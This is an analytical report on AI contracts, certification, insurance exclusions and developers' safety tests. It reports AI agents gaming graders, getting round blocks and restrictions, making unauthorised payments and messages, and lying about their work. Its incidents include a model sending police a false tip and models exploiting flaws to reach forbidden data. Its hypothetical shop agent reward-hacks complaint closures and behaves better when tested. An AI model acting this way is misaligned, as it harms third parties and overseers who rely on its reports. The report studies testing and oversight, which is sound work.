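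Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires the customer to evaluate its own product with "tests designed to detect the output of third-party content". The customer can use "guided red teaming", "systematic measurement" or any "equivalent approach". It must deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction" of other people's content that the tests reveal, keep a report of the results and repairs, and give the report to Microsoft if somebody makes a claim.

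The red team therefore only has to look for copying. Microsoft describes red teaming more broadly in a note on its safety evaluation tools, as "many kinds of probing, testing, and attacking of AI systems". An earlier version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* also told customers to test for "undesirable behaviors" in general. But a customer can still meet the copyright test even if it finds its chatbot giving dangerous advice and does nothing about it.

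The requirement is also easy to meet. The earlier example of a two-hour prompt session would probably qualify if the two employees spent it asking for song lyrics and newspaper articles and kept good notes. Microsoft sets no numerical threshold for "significant" or "ongoing", so a customer that found two copied paragraphs in 1,000 answers could argue that the copying was neither. A missing report is riskier for the customer than a bad result, because the customer has to prove that it met the conditions.

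Customers that build text products on Azure OpenAI usually also have to switch on two filters, one that blocks known protected text and one that blocks jailbreaks. Some run the protected-text filter asynchronously, so users see an answer before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter later flags the text, Microsoft does not cover it.

Microsoft's Product Terms forbid customers from trying to gain unauthorised access to a service by "intentionally evading or disrupting restrictions in Metaprompts". Read literally, this could forbid a tester from trying to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. Microsoft is unlikely to object to red teaming that it recommends, but a cautious customer would ask for written permission.

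Microsoft reworded the fifth condition on 1 August 2026. The August edition of *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a commentary by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that the condition no longer names Azure OpenAI and now covers every eligible product with configurable controls, even if the customer keeps the default settings. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes the August edit as a minor update for clarity. It lists another clarification of the AI terms on 15 November, but no change to the copyright test.

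Microsoft can change the list of mitigations without editing the Product Terms. It generally gives customers six months to adopt a new mitigation for an existing service, but one for a new feature can apply immediately. A customer should therefore save a dated copy of the list with each test report. In its June commentary, SAMexpert dates the latest version to 20 March 2026. It also reports that a customer who connects an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, loses cover for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the mitigations there. Berry (2025), an analyst who follows Microsoft's licensing, expects few customers to meet the commitment's conditions.

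### What suppliers promise about safety

For physical harm, the customer indemnifies the vendor instead. Microsoft's Product Terms define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, or damage property or the environment. Such use is at the customer's "own risk". If an injured person sues Microsoft, the customer must pay the damages and Microsoft's legal costs, even if the person claims Microsoft was negligent, and no liability cap applies.

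The customer must provide safety in the engineers' sense, by designing its product so that a failure of Microsoft's service does not make people, property or the environment less safe than is "reasonable, appropriate, and legal". The customer is also "solely responsible for any application or AI agent it creates". Since August, Microsoft has provided no warranty under its standard terms for the agents, code and prompts that its consultants leave behind, even if the customer paid for them. SAMexpert notes that customers are responsible for testing this material before they use it.

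Microsoft's terms give customers little information about how the underlying model performed in tests. In its voluntary commitments to the White House, Microsoft (2023) promised to refer Azure customers to any red-team results OpenAI made available. It also promised to give "key stakeholders" summaries of outside experts' tests of its own most capable new models. Like the other developers' commitments, these are not binding unless a contract repeats them.

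A buyer with bargaining power can ask for more. Business Law Today (2024) recommends an addendum in which the supplier warrants the system's performance, accuracy and "adherence to high ethical standards". A court could apply the accuracy warranty if the contract gave a figure, but the parties would probably disagree about what "high ethical standards" means. Suppliers reply that an AI model's answers vary too much for a firm guarantee. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* suggests warranties that depend on the complexity of the task, with remedies such as retraining the model or crediting part of the fee.

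TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found that 92% of the AI contracts it studied gave the supplier more rights over customer data than the service required, compared with 63% in the wider market, according to Stanford Law School. The unsigned site stateofai.pages.dev, citing TermScout and Stanford, reports that 33% of AI suppliers offer a standard indemnity for intellectual property claims and 88% cap their own liability, typically at a year's fees. These figures describe the contracts that one company collected, which may not be typical, and the 33% and 88% figures need checking against the original.

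None of these figures shows how many private contracts require red teaming, and no public study appears to have counted them. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* reports that many contracts do not address AI-specific issues.

### What buyers ask before they sign

Before signing a contract, a large buyer often sends the supplier a security questionnaire or checks the supplier's entry in a public registry. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs one such registry and publishes a set of AI controls for suppliers and auditors.

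Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* uses "alignment" in another sense, under which auditors examining a model provider's legal compliance are to "check alignment with emerging AI regulations" and with ethical frameworks. They review licences for training data, contracts with data suppliers and the process for keeping up with new laws. A company could pass this check with a model that deceives its users, because the auditor compares the company's paperwork with the rules.

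Yes-or-no questionnaires have a similar weakness. A supplier that had tested only for copied text could truthfully answer yes to "Do you red-team your AI products?" The buyer would learn more by asking for the date of the last test, the failures that testers looked for and the worst one they found.

### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It offers buyers a certificate for the agent itself, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a security executive, describes the standard as having more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

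Several controls require tests at least every three months:

| Test | What the testers look for |
|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | Angry or offensive replies, high-risk advice, bias and deception |
| Out-of-scope outputs | Answers on subjects that the agent should leave alone |
| Hallucinations | Invented facts |
| Tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's remit |

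LatticeFlow AI's summary of the controls lists the first two tests, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes the test for tool calls. To check for invented facts, a company must "appoint expert third-parties to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every 3 months", according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. It must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that the security domain includes adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

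This is a wider range of failures than most of the government documents cover. The auditing firm LRQA reports that certified companies put their agents through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. If none of 3,000 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, even if the simulations resembled real attacks. The published summaries of the controls do not set a maximum failure rate.

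AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, explains how the tests fit together. Its example is an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The company first shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on transactions and the log of what it did. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report records the criterion for passing, the faults, the repairs and the result of a second test. The company that deploys the agent, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

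AIUC argues in the same submission that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a company has properly controlled its agent. It also recommends reassessing an agent after a material change, such as a new model version, system prompt or tool. Quarterly tests alone could leave an altered agent untested for up to three months.

### Who tests, certifies and insures

The testers that AIUC calls third parties are not necessarily independent of AIUC. According to Zeltser, accredited auditors collect evidence and write reports while AIUC carries out the technical tests. AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A supplier could certify a simple agent that answers questions and advertise the certificate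 beside another agent that moves money.

Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that the company would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. That gives AIUC an incentive to test well, but only for losses the policy covers, and the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passes to other insurers.

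AIUC bases its case for insurers as testers on history. When the company launched, its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. Fortune also reports that UL Labs, which tests the safety of electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry. Insurers have good reason to find out which products cause claims, but testing AI agents differs from crash-testing cars in two ways. People who attack agents change their methods, while the wall in a crash test stays the same. A developer can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a car that passes stays much the same until its owner sells it.

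LRQA reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced an insurance policy for voice agents that was "unlocked" by AIUC-1 certification. Certified companies on the Cloud Security Alliance's registry can display an AIUC-1 mark, which the Alliance presents as a sign of "quarterly red-teaming". Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests examining the tests behind the safety and society domains, where a company can meet some requirements with documents alone.

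### Insurers' AI exclusions

Most businesses rely on older kinds of policy, such as commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Until recently, these policies rarely mentioned AI. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that insurers are now adding express terms about AI, sometimes to grant cover but more often to exclude it.

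The Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. (It is unrelated to ISO, the international standards body.) The narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" "arising out of" generative AI, which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). The broader form, CG 40 47, also excludes bodily injury and property damage.

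*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", gives the exclusions' shared definition of generative AI, which is a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition includes a support chatbot. The exclusions may also apply to an advertisement that an employee drafted with a writing assistant, because many US courts read "arising out of" broadly. If the advertisement defamed a competitor, the business could lose cover even though a person had checked every word.

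CG 40 48 contains no testing condition, so it would treat a company that had spent three months on expert red teaming the same as one that had done nothing. An insurer could instead exclude only untested systems, but excluding all systems is simpler because the insurer doesn't have to decide what counts as a test or judge from few past claims whether testing reduces losses.

The number of policies that contain an exclusion is not public. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three of the forms. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that other policies may still apply. For example, a cyber policy might cover a privacy claim, and directors' insurance might cover a claim that a company exaggerated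 what its AI could do.

Testing can still affect these policies through the application form. If an insurer asks whether a company tests its AI and the company gives a false answer, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy or refuse a claim. A dispute over the answer is more likely if the form does not define "test".

### A support agent under all three documents

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances builds a support agent on Azure OpenAI. The agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200. Fin, which sells such agents, explains in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that they carry more risk than a chatbot that only talks because they can open customer records, start processes and use other software. The shop wants Microsoft's copyright defence, a retail partner insists on AIUC-1, and the shop's liability policy includes CG 40 47.

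| Question | Microsoft's commitment | AIUC-1 | CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested? | The shop's agent | The agent that the shop submits | Nothing |
| For which failure? | Copying other people's content | Harmful, out-of-scope or invented answers, unauthorised actions and security faults | None |
| By whom? | The shop | Outside testers, including AIUC | Nobody |
| With how much effort? | No minimum | Tests at least every three months | None |
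| What counts as passing? | No "significant ongoing reproduction" left unaddressed | Criteria recorded for each test | No test restores the cover |
| What follows from failing? | The shop may lose Microsoft's defence | The shop may lose the certificate and any insurance that depends on it | The insurer does not pay for excluded losses in any case |

To satisfy the first two documents, the shop would arrange tests like these:

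1. Ask the agent for recipes from a well-known cookbook and pages from another manufacturer's manual, and compare the answers with the originals.
2. Provoke it into insulting a customer, treating customers with foreign names worse than others, or explaining how to open a microwave oven that is still plugged in.
3. Ask for tax advice.
4. Ask about a ten-year guarantee that does not exist.
5. Request a refund of $900, or a refund on a stranger's order.
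6. Hide an instruction to issue a refund in the text of a complaint.

The shop has no test to run for the CG 40 47 exclusion. It can ask the insurer to remove the exclusion, buy separate cover or accept the risk. If it buys a policy that depends on AIUC-1, the same quarterly tests would serve both the partner and the insurer.

The shop could do all this and still miss several failures, because none of the three documents clearly requires anyone to look for them:

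- The agent discourages customers from claiming refunds that the shop owes them, by politely asking for the receipt again and again. Every message is true, and the agent takes no unauthorised action.
- The shop measures the agent by the number of complaints it resolves, so the agent marks difficult complaints as resolved. This is reward hacking, but the agent has permission to close complaints.
- The agent recognises the quarterly tests and behaves better during them. AIUC-1 includes deception among harmful outputs, but a check for false statements to customers would not necessarily reveal this.
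- A faulty model update makes hundreds of shops' agents fail on the same day. AIUC raised shared dependence on one model with the Financial Stability Board, but a test of one shop's agent cannot measure it.

### Testing for one's own losses

There is a good argument for the shop testing mainly for losses it would have to pay for. It knows its products, its customers and what a wrong refund costs. It has no expertise in biological weapons, and if a thousand shops each tested the same model for knowledge of them, they would mostly repeat work the developer can do once. Khlaaf's argument for assessing one application at a time also supports a test plan built around the shop's own use.

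The law can also give the shop a reason to look for dangerous advice, because the shop may have to compensate an injured customer who sues. Microsoft's terms on high-risk use strengthen that reason, because the shop may have to pay Microsoft's costs as well as its own.

The argument fails if, for example, the shop has a 2% chance each year of a copyright claim that would cost $500,000. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 a year, so it is worth spending $4,000 on a test and report that keep Microsoft's defence in place, even if the test finds nothing.

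Now suppose the agent discourages 10,000 customers a year from claiming $15 each. They lose $150,000 altogether, and the shop keeps it. If customers who complain eventually recover 5% of the money, the shop is still $142,500 better off. A test that exposed the fault would cost the shop $4,000, and fixing the fault would end that gain. Few people will sue over $15, and an insurer that receives no claims has no reason to ask for the test. The shop might run it anyway for fear of losing customers, but only if customers can tell what the agent is doing.

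The argument for a buyer testing for its own losses is strongest when the people who may be harmed can make the buyer or its insurer pay. When harms are small, widespread or hidden, someone else has to require the test, such as a consumer regulator or a partner that writes it into the contract.

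## What contracts require beside what developers test

The online shop tests its support agent for copied text and wrong refunds because Microsoft and a retail partner give it an incentive to do so. The developer of the underlying model also runs tests and publishes many of them in a system card, a document released with a new model that reports its training, risks and test results. Comparing these cards with contract clauses is one way to find out whether the wording of the clauses affects what anyone tests.

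The comparison uses two cards from September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic replaced both in November with the models introduced in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Capabilities and misuse

Both developers measure dangerous capabilities against thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

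Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate AI research and concluded that the risk was low. Tests by the evaluation organisation METR supported that conclusion.

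OpenAI ran two kinds of jailbreak test to measure the model's resistance to misuse. The first used a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by other AI models. In the second, automated attackers adapted to each answer over several turns. The model passed the second test only if it withheld unsafe help in every attempt, so more attempts made the test harder.

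OpenAI's results on prompt injection depend heavily on the method of counting. In its internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks and counted a scenario as failed if any of 15 attempts succeeded. By that measure, Astra failed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

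The counting rule explains part of the gap. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁵). Gray Swan's attacks were presumably also harder to resist. If a contract required "99% resistance to prompt injection", the supplier could pass by citing the internal test, even though a persistent attacker might get through far more often.

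### Tests of what a model tends to do

OpenAI's propensity tests have the least in common with procurement language. Most of them put an agent in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish its task.

| What the testers did | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the agent just after a second model had blocked one of its commands as unsafe | Trying to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
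| Put a warning or an "access denied" error in its way | Trying to get round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Set very hard hacking problems and hid a second prize in the test equipment | Attacking the equipment | 55.4% | 0% |
| Left a message board with instructions to misbehave where the agent would find it | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Gave ambiguous tasks in email, sales and other office software | Causing a harmful side effect, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |

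The hacking test checks whether a model games its grader. The model proves it has solved a problem by returning a hidden piece of text, and a second prize gave it a way to cheat. Astra never tried for the second prize, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time.

OpenAI also checked whether models lied about their work. It gave them tasks that needed a web search, disabled the search tool and counted the final messages that didn't mention the problem. Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks, Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra.

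These rates would mislead a buyer who took them as forecasts. OpenAI chose situations that would provoke failures and switched off the safeguards that customers normally get. It also warns that the result of zero on the hacking test covers only two planted targets in one kind of task.

Anthropic's results were more mixed. Its automated behavioural audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly more misaligned overall than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore an explicit constraint or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was more likely than recent models to follow a system prompt instruction to state something false if it judged the harm to be low. During outside testing, it exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated this as low severity.

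### Which tests another document would have required

The next table matches the tests in the two cards with the documents that would have required them. It omits GSA's clause, which lets the government run almost any automated test but does not require any.

| Test in the cards | Where a duty to run it exists |
|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities | EU code of practice |
| Harmful manipulation | EU code of practice |
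| Jailbreaks | EU code, if the developer relies on the safeguard; AIUC-1, for a finished agent |
| Harmful requests and needless refusals | China's standard, for public services in China |
| Prompt injection | AIUC-1; the EU model clauses, if the buyer writes it into the annex |
| Political even-handedness | Energy Department's clause; elsewhere a US agency may request results |
| Invented facts | AIUC-1 |
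| Unauthorised payments and messages | AIUC-1, for a finished agent |
| False claims about finished work | AIUC-1 covers deception in general |
| Getting round a warning or taking a planted shortcut | No document by name; the EU code, if the developer treats it as evidence about loss of control |
| The model's own welfare | None |

The capability tests therefore match the European code well, but ordinary purchasing terms barely cover them. Almost nothing in the contracts or standards matches the propensity tests. AIUC-1 comes closest, but it covers a company's finished agent, whereas the developers tested their models in simulated workplaces.

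Even where the code requires an assessment, the developer has to interpret the result. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range for the second tier of Anthropic's manipulation threshold, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test no longer distinguished between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sound, but an auditor with only the score might have recorded a failure.

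A developer's test named in a contract can also become outdated. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to be informative. A supplier whose contract named those tests could keep passing them every year. OpenAI also changed some alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the Astra card, and corrected the model's health scores after finding a configuration error, so a buyer who relies on a system card should keep a dated copy.

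### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, the model used the tip form on a page about an unsolved homicide. It falsely wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description.

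Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it had never reached them.

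Suppose a federal agency had bought the same agent to check that public websites work, and the agent had sent the same tip. The agency would have trouble fitting the event into any category in its contract.

US federal law defines an incident as an event that unlawfully endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system, or that violates the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Whether the false tip was a security incident would depend on which half of that definition the agency used. Under the first half, a false record does slightly damage the integrity of a tip database, but the police saw no sign of a breach, and anyone could use the form. The agency would have a better case under the second half if its own acceptable use policy prohibited false statements to outsiders.

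It would not be a bias failure. The truth-seeking principle in M-26-04 applies to answers given to users who want factual information, but the model lied to a third party that had not prompted it. The tip also did not favour any political party or ideology.

The seven-day reporting duty in GSA's clause would not apply either, because Haiku's guardrails had not changed. They had never covered this case, and the clause does not require reporting a gap that existed from the start.

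Under AIUC-1, the tip would probably count as an unauthorised action, and a tester might also record it as deception. The supplier could reply that the instructions allowed form submissions. That defence would be much weaker in a separate case Fortune mentions, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

So most of the US terms would not cover the tip. Alignment researchers could classify it more easily, because nobody intended the model to send the police a fabricated sighting. The model may have met its specification while the specification failed to rule out an obvious harm, which is the gap between verification and validation that Casper and Mindermann describe. Anthropic says Claude was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That explanation is relevant to judging the model's tendencies, but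 it matters much less to detectives who might have spent a day on the tip.

Other cases that Anthropic disclosed at the same time would easily fit the contract categories. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and models that bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Bot Mutiny adds that in one of these cases Claude Mythos Preview used a university's own script to find the flaw, an incident any security officer would report.

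A reporting deadline alone would have helped the police little. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police say they heard on 7 October, nine days later. A seven-day deadline starting on discovery would have cut the 81-day delay by only two days. To shorten the 72 days before discovery, the contract would have to make the supplier check what the agent sends to outsiders, for instance by reviewing a weekly sample of the messages and forms. It could then require the supplier to report any that the agency had not asked for, whether or not the instructions forbade them.

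OpenAI's office-software test measures something very similar. In tasks designed to cause mistakes, Sol sent unauthorised messages to outsiders 12.9% of the time and Astra 1.7%. The test cannot show how Haiku would have scored, but it shows that a buyer could ask for a measured error rate.

### How measured duties displace unmeasured ones

Adding a duty to a contract can reduce testing for whatever the contract leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines how to pay someone who has several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity and clear speech, which the test does not cover.

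In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between task 1 and task 2 and receives

pay = fixed fee + α₁ × (measured result on task 1) + α₂ × (measured result on task 2)

Each measured result is the worker's effort on that task plus random error, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for one more unit of each result. Suppose an hour of either task is equally tiring. Moving an hour from task 2 to task 1 is then no more tiring and changes the worker's pay by α₁ − α₂. The worker will do both tasks only if the two rewards are equal. If nobody can measure task 2, α₂ is zero, and the worker will put all their effort into task 1 for any positive reward.

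For an AI supplier, task 1 might be a bias benchmark named in the contract, and task 2 an open-ended search for ways an agent might harm outsiders. Say the supplier has 100 tester-days a year, and spending d days on either task reduces expected losses by 10√d thousand dollars. The square root represents diminishing returns, since testers find the easy faults early.

| Situation | Days on the benchmark | Days on the search | Losses prevented |
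|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier divides its time equally | 50 | 50 | $141,000 |
| Contract takes 80 of the 100 days | 80 | 20 | $134,000 |
| Contract takes all 100 days | 100 | 0 | $100,000 |
| Contract takes 80 days, and the supplier hires testers for 40 more | 80 | 60 | $167,000 |
| Supplier tested nothing before, and the contract requires 40 days | 40 | 0 | $63,000 |

With these numbers, a duty that takes most of the budget does only modest damage, because the supplier can still find the easy faults in the remaining 20 days. The damage becomes serious when the supplier stops searching altogether. This assumes a fixed budget. If the buyer pays for the extra work, or the supplier had done no testing, the same clause makes people safer.

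The model leaves out cases where one task helps with the other. A team that builds a simulated office to test for hidden instructions can also use it to look for unauthorised messages, so requiring the first test reduces the work needed for the second. A list of political questions helps much less with a test of payments.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when one task can be measured and another important task cannot, a weak incentive on the measurable task, or none, can be better than a strong one. A buyer could apply this by paying for a fixed number of days of open-ended testing, regardless of what the testers find. They also recommend giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. A contract could require two teams with separate budgets, so that a benchmark deadline cannot take days away from open-ended testing.

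### Evidence from other mandates

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares AI developers' tests before and after a purchasing clause took effect. The clauses are too new, and suppliers rarely disclose their testing budgets. Studies of other industries give some idea of what to expect.

The US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in 2002. Susan Feng Lu's *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012) found that homes improved on the measures the government reported and got worse on others, as the multitask model predicts. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Gregory Kruse's *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (2009) found that unreported care improved overall, but the gains were concentrated in homes that scored well or improved a lot on the published measures. In low-scoring homes, unreported care stayed the same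 or declined. If AI suppliers behave similarly, it will mostly be the weaker ones that shift effort away from what isn't measured.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published report is exempt or broke the law. The audits compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could comply without checking whether its tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants or picks good candidates.

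Who pays the auditor may matter as much as the duty to hire one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

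Rechecking the work of AI testers would be harder than rechecking a pollution reading, which a chemist can repeat, because two competent red teams may find different faults. Still, most of the documents let the supplier choose the tester, as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors before the experiment. The European code's rule against financial dependence addresses part of this problem, and assigning testers at random would go further.

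### Safety scores that follow capability

A mandate also fails if the required score measures the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues gave dozens of models a single score for general ability and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The two were closely correlated for many benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and which developers had often used to test honesty. Results on other benchmarks, including some for bias, were not closely correlated with ability.

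A buyer who gave extra points for a high TruthfulQA score would therefore mostly reward the larger model. This would have some value, because a model that has more knowledge will give residents fewer false statements by mistake. But the score is poor evidence of whether a model makes false statements when it has the correct information, a fault that Anthropic found had increased in Mythos 5.1.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of benchmarks and safety failures and describes how, in both areas, a score can improve while the property it stands for remains uncertain. It cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly or very highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for the test to separate them. A pass mark on such a test would admit every serious bidder. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks,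 only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Ulurmak and Kurban also examined public evidence on ten leading models. They found no safety protocol that covered several kinds of failure and that developers applied consistently. The developers used different attacks, numbers of attempts and graders, so a clause requiring "industry-standard safety testing" would not establish which of these to use.

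### Whether developers would test anyway

The tests in the two cards suggest that purchasing terms have little influence on what leading developers do. No contract clause requires OpenAI's hacking test or Anthropic's study of model welfare. OpenAI designed the hacking test after one of its agents broke into Hugging Face. After the false tip and similar cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and changed its training. Anthropic's political bias test also predates the federal order on that subject. Reputation, fear of another incident and the companies' own safety policies explain these decisions better than any contract does.

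Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, but it engages outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, a plan for meeting obligations that include California's law on frontier AI and the European code. This is the clearest sign in either card of testing tied to an outside rule. It doesn't prove that the rule caused the testing, because the US government's institute was already studying agents built on Claude in January 2025, before the code existed.

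This explanation is probably right about which tests leading developers run, since a few sentences in a federal contract are unlikely to change a research programme documented in hundreds of pages. But it leaves out what happens after a bad result. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that, without the extra safeguards customers get, the model refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model compared. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, which many buyers would welcome. A contract that required only testing would give no remedy to a customer who disliked this tradeoff. That customer would need the contract to set a minimum refusal rate for malicious requests, measured on the product as delivered.

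Developers can also stop voluntary testing, and outsiders learn only what the developers choose to tell them about it. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight laboratory Transluce, a former head of CAISI, called Anthropic's disclosure of the police tip and related cases encouraging. He added that it underlined the need for credible third-party verification.

Contract wording probably matters most for smaller suppliers, which build products on somebody else's model. Many have no published safety policy or system card and little public reputation to protect. Their changes can also undo the developer's work. In OpenAI's office tests, Sol made unauthorised payments in 38.0% of cases with only its training to guide it. The rate fell to 7.4% when the testers added OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user first. A small company that built a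 purchasing agent on Sol and wrote its own instructions might leave that policy out. A clause requiring the company to test the finished agent for unauthorised payments would probably reveal the mistake, but OpenAI's published figures or a clause requiring it to "red-team the model" would not.
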